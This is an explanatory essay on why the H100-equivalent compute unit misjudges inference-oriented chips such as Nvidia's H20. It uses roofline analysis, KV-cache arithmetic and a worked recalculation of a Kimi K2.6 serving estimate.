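# Why the H100-equivalent misjudges chips built for inference, and which measures track serving capacity

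## What the H100-equivalent counts

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing power for AI chips. It expresses a collection of chips of any make as the number of Nvidia H100s that could in principle perform as many arithmetic operations per second. The definition comes from *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI. Analysts use the unit to add up the world's AI hardware, compare data centres, and estimate how much computing power a company or country has.

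The H100-equivalent seems to undercount some chips. One example is the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes it as a downgraded relative of the H100, designed to stay within American export limits. One H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, but it reads its memory faster than an H100 and can generate text with a trained language model about as fast. A company with 100,000 H20s therefore has about 15,000 H100e, although for some kinds of work its capacity is much closer to that of 100,000 H100s. The gap arises because the unit covers only some parts of a chip.

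### The parts of a chip and its two jobs

AI chips do a very large number of simple calculations at once. A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. To run the model, the chip's arithmetic units multiply these weights by other numbers and add up the results. Engineers measure the speed of these units in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches and tests AI hardware, lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

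Bits are the zeros and ones that store each number. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits per number, while FP8 and INT8 use 8. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but it takes less memory to store and less work to multiply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and the two H100 figures fit it almost exactly.

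Before the arithmetic units can multiply a weight, they have to read it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and holds the weights and the working data. The H100's HBM has a capacity of 80 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, which is the rate at which it can pass data to the arithmetic units. At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, so a model with 70 billion weights fills 70 gigabytes, and an H100 needs about 21 thousandths of a second to read through it once.

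Many models are too large for one chip, so the links between chips also matter. H100s usually sit in groups of eight, and each chip can exchange 450 gigabytes per second with others in its group, about a seventh of its memory bandwidth. Traffic that leaves the group is slower, at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second per chip according to the comparison table in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The H100e measures only arithmetic speed, but the specification sheet also lists memory size, memory bandwidth and link speed, and a designer can raise or lower each of the four more or less separately.

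How much that omission matters depends on whether the chip is training a model or running one. Training produces a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, comparing its predictions with the words that actually came next, and repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the error, often for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Because the training text already exists, the chip can process many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) together, and it uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations. When a model writes an answer, it has to finish one token before it can start the next. Unless the chip serves many users at once, it uses each fetched weight in very few calculations, and its arithmetic units sit idle most of the time. Epoch AI itself notes that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, is often the bottleneck in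 inference.

### The formula and the reasons behind it

For each type of chip, Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. For a mixed stock the results add up:

$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{P_i}{P_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$, $P_i$ is their peak speed, and $P_{\text{H100}}$ is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPU v7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Some older chips have no 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses their 16-bit speed instead.

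The definition specifies "dense" performance because vendors often advertise a doubled figure. Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros, so if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, the chip processes only the others and in theory works twice as fast. For the H100, the doubled figure would be almost 4,000 trillion. Spheron's *GPU spec sheet vs real world performance explained* points out that real workloads do not have zeros in that pattern. A total that mixed one vendor's dense figures with another's doubled ones would count the second vendor's chips at twice their dense performance.

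Epoch AI uses a reference chip because people find it easier to grasp than raw operations per second. That seems fair, since few readers could say whether $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second, the approximate peak of 15 million H100e, is a lot. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By October 2025, Nvidia had sold about four million H100s and H200s outside China, according to Epoch AI. A different reference chip would multiply every total by the same constant, so the choice doesn't affect comparisons.

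The choice of 8-bit operations could matter more. Epoch AI justifies it by saying that 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference, and for training at the major AI labs. The claim about training is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) searched technical reports and code for the number format used to train each of 837 notable models, and identified it for 272. BF16 was dominant, FP8 was only emerging, and on past patterns FP8 would become the standard around 2028. This is consistent with the claim about the major labs, because early adopters tend to be close to the frontier and the frontier labs publish the least about how they train, but it means the claim rests partly on informed belief.

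In most comparisons, it makes no difference whether the H100-equivalent is based on 16-bit or 8-bit speed. If two chips both double their speed each time the numbers get half as long, the ratio between them is the same at either length. The exceptions are chips that don't follow this pattern, especially newer ones with fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks and an 8-bit unit doesn't count.

### What people use it for

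The H100-equivalent is most clearly useful for counting sales, because chips now differ too much in computing power for a count of units to mean much. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips in the mix were more powerful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total, summed over all the large designers, of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026.

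Analysts also use H100-equivalents to describe single sites and the chips available to each developer. Epoch AI estimated that the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, for a time the largest known, was equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Estimates by developer differ from estimates by owner because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often works backwards from electrical power or spending. The resulting figures contain two separate errors, one in the estimated number of chips and one in the conversion of each chip into H100s. The published ranges, which for sales typically span a factor of about two from end to end, cover only the error in the number of chips, because the conversion is set by definition.

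Policy analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e) to estimate how far one country is behind another. Epoch AI has estimated in H100e how much computing power smugglers brought into China, and *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* (2026), from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, put the country's whole stock at 2.5 to 2.8 million. US export law uses a similar measure, Total Processing Performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. Arithmetic speed also influences how people compare chips when they don't name a unit. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calls the H200 "almost 6x as powerful" as the H20, which is close to the ratio of the two chips' arithmetic speeds but far from the ratio of their memory bandwidths.

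The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, which is 141 gigabytes instead of 80. The sales estimates put the two chips in one category and count each as one H100e, so the unit doesn't reflect the extra memory that Nvidia's customers paid more for.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, and warns that performance in practice can differ from them. It still argues that operations per second is the most useful single measure, because performing operations is the basic purpose of an AI chip.

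Model FLOP utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) gives a typical range of 35–50% for well-optimised work and as little as 10–20% for the rest. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with public weights. It did most of that arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so each chip achieved about 400 trillion. That is about a fifth of the 1,979 trillion used to define the H100e.

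A shortfall of this size would ruin an absolute measure. The H100e is a ratio, however, and a shortfall that all chips share cancels out. Let $u$ stand for utilisation on some particular job, measured against the 8-bit peak. The real worth of a chip on that job, in H100s, is then

$$\frac{P_i \, u_i}{P_{\text{H100}} \, u_{\text{H100}}} = \text{(H100e per chip)} \times \frac{u_i}{u_{\text{H100}}}$$

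If every chip reaches 40% utilisation, the last fraction is one and the unit is exactly right. The more utilisation differs between chips, the larger the error. For example, a chip rated at 1.3 H100e that reaches 30% on a job where the H100 reaches 40% is worth 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 H100s on that job.

Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing AMD's MI300X on training. Its specifications suggested it should have had a huge advantage over Nvidia's H100 and H200, but they found that the specifications did not represent what a user could expect in practice. AMD's software has had time to change since those results were published in December 2024, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. Even so, how much of a chip's peak performance a user gets depends on software as well as hardware, and the H100-equivalent formula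 leaves out software.

The H20 needs a much larger correction in the opposite direction. Its peak arithmetic speed is 15% of the H100's. Generating text at the same rate with the same model and number format takes the same number of operations per second on either chip, so the H20 can match the H100 only when the H100 is using 15% or less of its arithmetic capacity. The H20's good performance in inference therefore implies that most of the H100's arithmetic capacity is idle during that work. The imbalance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been growing for a long time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic speed had doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1. Over eight years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 11 and memory bandwidth by about 4.

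### Why it suits training, and what it misses there

The assumption of similar utilisation holds up best for large training runs. The calculations are big and parallel, each weight is used many times each time it is read from memory, and a developer who has rented tens of thousands of chips has good reason to tune the software. If two such runs both fall within the 35–50% that Shafiq and Biewer give for well-optimised work, and use the same number format, the correction factor must lie between 0.7 and about 1.4. That margin of error is tolerable in an estimate of a country's or a company's training capacity, since the chip counts are often less certain than that.

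The H100e also ignores two losses that grow with the number of chips in a run. One comes from coordination. Ten chips that each perform 10 trillion operations per second deliver less than 100 trillion together, because they have to exchange results and wait for one another, as the older essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* explains. The other comes from hardware failures. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cites a mean time to failure of about eight hours for a training job on 1,024 GPUs in its *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results*, and each failure erases the work done since the last saved copy. A developer who reaches a given H100e total with many weak chips therefore loses more computing capacity than one who reaches it with a few strong ones.

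Basing the H100-equivalent on 8-bit speed can also misstate how much training a chip can do. The H100 is rated twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but Lockwood, in *Low precision training*, reports benchmarks in which FP8 training was far less than twice as fast. To keep 8-bit training accurate, software has to rescale the numbers in small blocks. The H100 has no hardware for this, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does. An H100e of Blackwell chips can therefore deliver more 8-bit training than an H100e of H100s.

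ChinaTalk combines several of these objections in a thought experiment about two countries with 2 million H100e each. "Nvidiana" reaches that total with 1.55 million chips, 300,000 of them from the newest generations and closely linked in a few data centres. "Huaweiopolis" needs about 7 million, most of them weak and only 50,000 of them at the frontier, scattered over several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of models and that Huaweiopolis cannot, however many more chips it adds. The argument is plausible for training, but it is not a measurement, and "cannot" is probably too strong because the disadvantage is primarily a loss of efficiency.

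ChinaTalk's argument is weaker for inference. It says Huaweiopolis's chips would have too little memory bandwidth, which may well be true of older Chinese accelerators. But it also names the H20 as typical of the 6.5 million weak chips that make up most of the country's stock. One H100e equals between six and seven H20s, and each H20 has faster memory than an H100. Per H100e, the H20 part of the stock would therefore have more than six times the memory bandwidth of a stock of H100s.

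## Why reading a prompt and writing an answer use a chip differently

Extra memory bandwidth helps only when a chip would otherwise be waiting for its memory. How often that happens depends largely on the stage of inference. In prefill a model reads the user's prompt, and in decode it writes the answer. Both stages run on the same chip with the same weights, but prefill usually keeps the arithmetic units busy and decode usually leaves them idle.

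### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model is a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, one layer at a time. It fetches a layer's weights from memory and applies them to every token. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chip can therefore use a weight up to 8,000 times after fetching it once. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the first token of the answer.

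Every layer also contains an attention step, in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The layer computes two lists of numbers for each token. The first, called a key, determines how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the second, called a value, is the information they receive from it. A token's keys and values stay the same for the rest of the conversation, so the software keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

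Decode produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. At each step, the newest token goes through all the layers, uses every key and value stored in the cache, and adds its own. The chip therefore has to read the weights and the whole cache again for each token.

The KV cache is still well worth using. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that without a cache the chip would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token, and the arithmetic for attention would grow with the cube of the text's length instead of its square. The cache avoids this extra arithmetic but adds memory traffic, which is part of the reason decode depends so heavily on bandwidth.

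How big the cache gets depends on the model. In a common design, its size per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, applies this to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. It has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, so at two bytes per number each token takes up 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes, against 140 gigabytes for the weights in the same 16-bit format.

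Prefill accounts for most of the delay before a user sees the first word. Decode sets how many output tokens per second each user receives, a measure called interactivity.

### Serving many users at once

Servers process many requests together to keep the arithmetic units busier during decode. The number of requests in one step is the batch size. The chip fetches the weights once per step and uses them for every request in the batch, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to one warehouse trip that fills many orders. But each user's conversation has its own cache, so doubling the number of users doubles the bytes of cache to read.

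If memory bandwidth is the only limit, a decode step takes at least

$$T_{\text{step}} = \frac{\text{bytes of weights} + B \times \text{bytes of cache per user}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, and the chips produce $B / T_{\text{step}}$ tokens per second between them. How To Scale Your Model puts numbers into this for LLaMA 2 13B, an older Meta model with an unusually large cache, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context. One user gets about 200 tokens per second. Eight users together get 659. At 240 users the total would be only 964, or four tokens per second each, and the chips run out of memory at around 16 users anyway. With a cache one-fifth as large, the same chips could in theory produce 4,529 tokens per second for 240 users, though they still wouldn't have enough memory for that many.

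Larger batches therefore help a lot while the weights make up most of the memory traffic, and much less once the caches do. For Llama 3 70B, Singh calculates that cache reads overtake weight reads at 427,000 tokens of context with one user, 13,400 tokens per user with 32 users, and 1,700 tokens per user with 256 users.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, gave engineers a simple way to tell which limit applies to a given job on a given chip:

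$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\; \beta \times I)$$

$P$ is the chip's peak number of operations per second, $\beta$ is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and $I$ is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte read from memory. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the line rises until the ridge point, at $I = P/\beta$, and is flat after it. Work with an intensity below the ridge point is bandwidth-bound, because the memory can't supply data fast enough, while work above it is compute-bound, because the arithmetic units are already running at full speed.

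The paper's first example shows how a count based on peak speed can mislead. AMD's Opteron X4 processor had slightly more than four times the peak speed of its predecessor, the X2, but the same memory bandwidth, so the ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Williams and colleagues point out that a program needed an intensity above 1 to run any faster on the X4. A count in "X2-equivalents" would have rated each X4 as four X2s, although it was equivalent to only one for programs with an intensity below 1.

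AI chips have far higher ridge points. The H100's 8-bit ridge point is 591 operations per byte, which is its peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second divided by its bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Its 16-bit ridge point is 295. For the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and dense peaks of 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 10,000 trillion at 4 bits. Their ridge points are therefore 625 at 8 bits and 1,250 at 4 bits.

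Decode for one user has an intensity of only about 2 operations per byte, because each weight takes up one byte at 8 bits and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. At that intensity, an H100 can use at most 2/591 of its arithmetic speed, or about a third of one percent. Each additional user adds another two operations per byte of weights, so it takes about 295 users to reach the ridge. Prefill reaches it without batching when a prompt has more than about 295 tokens, because each weight is applied to every token in the prompt. How To Scale Your Model gives the corresponding threshold for a TPU v5e in 16-bit arithmetic as 240 tokens.

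Those thresholds apply only to the weights. Reading the cache supports very little arithmetic per byte at any batch size, because each additional user adds bytes to read as well as operations. For Llama 3 70B in 16-bit format, attention performs 8 operations per byte of cache. For weights and cache together at 128,000 tokens of context, Singh's formulas give an intensity of 2.6 operations per byte for one user and at most 11.3 for any number of users. Both figures are far below the H100's 16-bit ridge point of 295.

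Singh concludes that decode is memory-bound in every case that matters. This seems right for Llama-type models with long contexts, but it is less clear for short contexts and very large batches. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) counts the layers outside attention as compute-bound when batches are large. Attention designs also differ considerably in how much arithmetic they perform per byte of cache.

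The roofline gives an upper limit on performance, assuming that a chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time without either slowing the other. In practice the two overlap imperfectly, so measured performance tends to level off gradually around the ridge point, and increasing the batch size somewhat past that point still brings small gains.

### A rack of chips serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Emberson and Sevilla, applies this reasoning to a complete serving system to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It appeared in a newsletter series that Epoch AI reserves for its writers' own views. The calculation is useful here because it is explicit enough to check.

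The system is a GB200 NVL72, a rack in which Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips closely enough to work on one model together. Nvidia lists its dense 4-bit speed as 720 quadrillion operations per second, its memory as 13.4 terabytes and its memory bandwidth as 576 terabytes per second. The same specification sheet also lists 720 quadrillion for 8-bit operations, but that figure assumes sparsity, which doubles it. The dense 8-bit speed is 360 quadrillion.

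Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, according to Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.6* (2026). Most of its layers contain 384 blocks of weights called experts, and each token goes through eight of these plus one that all tokens share. Emberson and Sevilla assume that the weights take up half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in all, and that every request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The 500-gigabyte figure is slightly too low because the attention weights and a few others are not in the 4-bit format, according to *Kimi K2.5*, a page of technical notes on the previous version, which has the same core architecture.

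In the article's model, a stage takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is longer. In prefill, each token needs two operations for each of the 32 billion active weights. For 8,000 tokens at 720 quadrillion operations per second, this takes 0.71 milliseconds (ms) per user. Attention adds about 0.18 ms at 8-bit speed, assuming the average token draws on half the prompt. The total is about 0.9 ms per user, which the article rounds to 1. The rack needs 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.87 ms to read the weights once, however many prompts it processes together, and writing the new cache takes negligible time. Arithmetic and data movement therefore take about equally long with one user, and prefill is clearly compute-bound with two or more.

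In decode, the rack reads the weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 ms in total. It also reads each user's cache 1,000 times. Kimi K2.6 stores 35,136 bytes of cache per token, about a ninth as much as Llama 3 70B, so an average context of 8,500 tokens takes up 299 megabytes and adds 0.52 ms per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic for all 1,000 tokens takes only 0.28 ms per user. Decode on its own is therefore bandwidth-bound at every batch size, because each additional user adds more memory-reading time than arithmetic time.

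Kimi K2.6's division into experts raises the number of users needed to reach the Blackwell chip's 4-bit ridge point. An ordinary model with 4-bit weights would need about 310, because each user adds four operations per byte of weights. In Kimi K2.6 each token uses only about 3% of the weights, but a large batch needs nearly all the experts at every step, so the rack still has to read nearly all the weights. Counting only those reads, the model would need almost 9,800 users to reach the ridge point.

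### Overlapping the two stages with chunked prefill

Prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic units idle, so it makes sense to run them together. Chunked prefill does this by cutting a long prompt into pieces and adding one piece to each decode step. The rack already has to fetch the weights for the decoding users, and the same fetch can be used to process the prompt tokens.

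*SARATHI* (2023) introduced the method, and *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) developed it into a serving system. If a server adds a complete long prompt to a decode step, everyone else's answer stalls until that prompt is finished. In one Sarathi-Serve test, prefill speed levelled off at about 512 tokens, so prompt pieces of that size already used the arithmetic units well while delaying other users much less.

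With chunked prefill, a batch takes as long as its total arithmetic or its total data movement, whichever is larger. Emberson and Sevilla write this, in milliseconds, as

$$t_{\text{cycle}} \approx \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)$$

Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 870 users. Below that number, the rack spends most of its time reading weights, and additional users add little time. Above it, arithmetic limits total output to 1,000 tokens per 1.5 ms, or 667,000 tokens per second, so each additional user slows the others' answers.

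Some of the article's figures are inconsistent. It gives the arithmetic time for decoding as 0.3 ms per user "for each decoding step", but that value covers the whole answer, and the formula uses 0.5 ms instead. It also gives the rack's output as both 610,000 and 640,000 tokens per second. The table compares the article's values with ones recalculated from the model's architecture and the rack's specifications.

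| Quantity | Emberson and Sevilla | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill arithmetic per user | 1 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Decode arithmetic per user, whole answer | 0.3 ms, later 0.5 ms | 0.28 ms |
| One read of all weights | 0.87 ms | 0.87 ms |
| Average cache per user in decode | 265 MiB | 285 MiB (299 MB) |
| Cache reads per user, whole answer | 0.5 ms | 0.52 ms |
| Batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit | about 870 | about 1,300 |
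| Maximum output tokens per second | 610,000, later 640,000 | about 860,000 |

The last two recalculated values assume that all data movement can overlap with all arithmetic. According to a footnote in the article, this is too optimistic. Users share the weights but not the caches, so attention has to run separately and can't overlap with the rest. With attention counted separately, each user in a large batch takes 0.80 ms for the arithmetic with the weights, 0.18 ms for attention in prefill and 0.52 ms for reading the cache in decode. The total is 1.5 ms, which matches the article's formula and again gives a maximum of about 667,000 tokens per second. The published totals therefore look about right, even though the steps leading to them contain small errors. The threshold of 870 users is less certain. It rises to roughly 1,100 when attention is counted separately, so it can only be given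 as about a thousand.

Data centres also deal with the mismatch by running prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, a practice that *HyPAIC* (2026) describes as common where operators have several clusters of chips. An operator who does this could in principle buy chips with fast arithmetic for prefill and chips with fast memory for decode.

### What speculative decoding changes

Speculative decoding makes each read of the weights yield more than one token. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single step, much as it would process a short prompt. The main model keeps the guesses before the first one it would not have produced itself. Newer models often have a built-in module for guessing instead of a separate draft model, but the effect is the same.

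The method saves bandwidth but requires some extra arithmetic, because the main model also processes the guesses that it then rejects. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* found that it could up to double generation speed at the same cost. Emberson and Sevilla assume that the best current implementations speed up decode by a factor of three and complete requests by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because the method doesn't speed up prefill.

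The overall speedup applies to a rack that runs prefill and decode one after the other. With 870 users, prefill takes about 0.87 seconds and decode 1.3 seconds, so cutting decode to a third makes the whole batch about 1.7 times as fast. On a rack that already uses chunked prefill, the same formulas give small batches the full threefold speedup but show no gain at 870 users, where arithmetic is already the limit. If the extra arithmetic for rejected guesses is ignored, the crossover at which arithmetic becomes the limit drops to about 220 users. The rack can then reach its maximum output with a quarter of the users and give each of them a much faster answer.

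### How far real systems fall short

The theoretical model leaves out traffic between chips, software overhead and uneven use of the experts. To correct for this, Emberson and Sevilla compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public collection. They fitted three numbers so that the predicted waiting time for the first token and the time per token afterwards best matched the measurements. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with an added fixed delay of 5 ms per token.

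These corrections cut the rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Almost all of the reduction comes from the 65% compute figure, which alone would lower the estimate to 416,000. The bandwidth figure is much worse but hardly matters at maximum output, because the rack is compute-bound there.

The fixed delay matters a great deal for smaller batches. With 200 users, a decode step takes 0.97 ms in theory. At 30% of peak bandwidth it takes 3.2 ms, and the fixed delay brings that to 8.2 ms, more than eight times the theoretical value. This fits the reported finding that the uncorrected model overestimated the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, and by less for runs with high output. The corrections also reduce bandwidth more than arithmetic, so the rack stays bandwidth-bound up to a larger number of users. Without speculative decoding, the threshold in the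 article's formula rises from 870 users to roughly 4,500.

The fit uses only one value of each efficiency for all hardware and settings, and the bandwidth figure probably includes time chips spend exchanging data with each other. The runs with the highest output used far fewer chips than a full rack, so 400,000 is an extrapolation and may well be too high. SemiAnalysis reports a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip for Kimi K2.5 on this type of rack, with requests of the same length. Across the rack's 72 chips, that would exceed even the theoretical maximum for output, so the figure presumably includes input tokens. If it does, a full rack outputs only about 100,000 tokens per second.

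### Why operations and bandwidth have no fixed exchange rate

A single unit that covered both arithmetic and memory bandwidth would need a fixed exchange rate between operations per second and bytes per second. No fixed rate works, because the relative value of the two depends on how many users the rack is serving. In the Kimi K2.6 calculation with 200 users, doubling the rack's bandwidth would double its output, while doubling its arithmetic speed would add nothing. With 5,000 users on the same hardware and model, the reverse is true.

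Batch size depends partly on how quickly users expect an answer, so a company's choice of product affects the rate. The length and history of the prompt affect the rate more. The next table extends the calculation to longer requests, each with 1,000 output tokens, assuming perfect overlap and no speculative decoding.

| Input | Arithmetic per user | Cache reads per user | Arithmetic is the limit above |
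|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 new tokens | 1.2 ms | 0.5 ms | about 1,300 users |
| 25,000 new tokens | 4.6 ms | 1.6 ms | about 280 users |
| 128,000 new tokens | 60 ms | 7.8 ms | about 17 users |
| 127,000 stored tokens, 1,000 new | 3.7 ms | 7.8 ms | no number of users |

Longer prompts shift the work towards arithmetic, because the computation needed for attention in prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. Emberson and Sevilla find the same trend, but the number of users drops more steeply in their results, to 130 at 25,000 tokens.

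The last row reverses the result. Coding agents and long chats resend nearly the same text at every turn, and servers can keep the cache from the previous turn instead of repeating the prefill. This removes most of the arithmetic, but decode still has to read the entire cache for every token. A request with 128,000 tokens of context can be strongly compute-bound if the text is new, or bandwidth-bound at any batch size if the text is already cached. Emberson and Sevilla describe long-context work such as software engineering as more deeply memory-bound. That is plausible for agents whose earlier turns are cached, but their calculation treats every request as a single new turn, and for such requests it implies that long-context work is less memory-bound.

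HBM is scarce, so servers often move old caches to ordinary memory outside the chip. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) finds that prefill, normally compute-bound, becomes memory-bound when it has to bring large caches back. The usual connection carries about 64 gigabytes per second, by Singh's figures, so the 42-gigabyte cache of a long Llama 3 70B conversation takes about two-thirds of a second to return. The connection's speed sets that delay, not the chip's arithmetic speed or HBM bandwidth.

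The roofline formula turns all this into a statement about the H100-equivalent. For work of intensity $I$, a chip of type $i$ is worth

$$\frac{\min(P_i,\; \beta_i I)}{\min(P_{\text{H100}},\; \beta_{\text{H100}} I)}$$

Leaving aside differences in software, the number of H100s a chip can replace depends on the work's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations performed per byte read from memory. When the intensity is high, this number equals the ratio of the two chips' arithmetic speeds, which is the H100e rating. When the intensity is low, it equals the ratio of their memory bandwidths, and at intermediate intensities it falls between the two ratios. A GB200 chip has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so its rating is nearly right for either kind of work. For AMD's MI300X the ratios are 1.3 and 1.6, so the rating moderately understates its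 decode capacity. An H20 can replace anywhere from 0.15 of an H100 to slightly more than one, depending on the intensity.

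## The H20 worked through: slow arithmetic, fast memory

An H20 is equivalent to between 0.15 and 1.19 H100s, depending on the batch size and the model. The design of the model's attention layers alone can change the result by a factor of seven. The best-known early estimate was at the top of this range. In November 2023, before the H20 had shipped, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) estimated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was more than 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference, and the article's headline names the H20.

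### Specifications

| | H20 | H20-3e | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second, trillions | 296 | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Dense 16-bit operations per second, trillions | 148 | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Memory, GB | 96 | 141 | 80 | 141 |
| 8-bit ridge point, operations per byte | 74 | 62 | 591 | 412 |
| H100e per chip | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
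| Bandwidth relative to the H100 | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1 | 1.43 |

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed because they contain the same processor die, according to the Institute for Progress. NVIDIA lists the H100's doubled 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, and the H200's datasheet rounds this to 4,000 trillion (NVIDIA, 2024).

The H20's figures are less official. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer who couldn't find a datasheet was advised to contact the sales team. The numbers in circulation come from people who run or sell the chip. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese payments company Ant Group serves models on H20s, and the specifications it gives for the chip match the reseller's listing in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around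 US export bans*. The H20-3e, a later version with the H200's memory, has the same H100e rating as the original, although it reads its memory 20% faster.

Several comparisons below use the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China. It has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but slower links to other chips, so it can stand in for the H100 wherever those links don't matter.

### Decode speed as the batch grows

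Leaving the KV cache aside for now, a chip with bandwidth $\beta$ and peak speed $P$ needs at least $\max(W/\beta,\; 2BW/P)$ seconds per decode step for $W$ 8-bit weights and $B$ users. Dividing the H100's time by the H20's gives the H20's relative speed. $W$ cancels, so the result is the same for a dense model of any size:

$$r(B) = \begin{cases} 1.19 & B \le 37 \\ 44.2/B & 37 < B < 295 \\ 0.15 & B \ge 295 \end{cases}$$

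With up to 37 users, memory bandwidth limits both chips and the H20 is 19% faster. Beyond 37, arithmetic limits the H20, so each additional user lengthens its steps, while the H100's steps still take the same time. The chips tie at about 44 users. The H20 runs at 69% of the H100's speed with 64 users and 35% with 128. From about 295 users, arithmetic limits both chips, and the ratio of their speeds equals the H20's H100e rating.

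Running a model with 70 billion weights for a single user, an H20 could generate at most 57 tokens per second and an H100 could generate at most 48. The H20's total output stops growing at about 2,100 tokens per second, which it reaches with 37 users. The H100's total output keeps growing until it reaches about 14,100 tokens per second with 295 users, if their caches fit in memory.

Chips don't reach their listed speeds, but this changes the H20's threshold only slightly. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured 81% of the listed bandwidth and 89% of the listed 8-bit speed on a cluster of 16 H20s. At those speeds, arithmetic becomes the limit at 41 users instead of 37.

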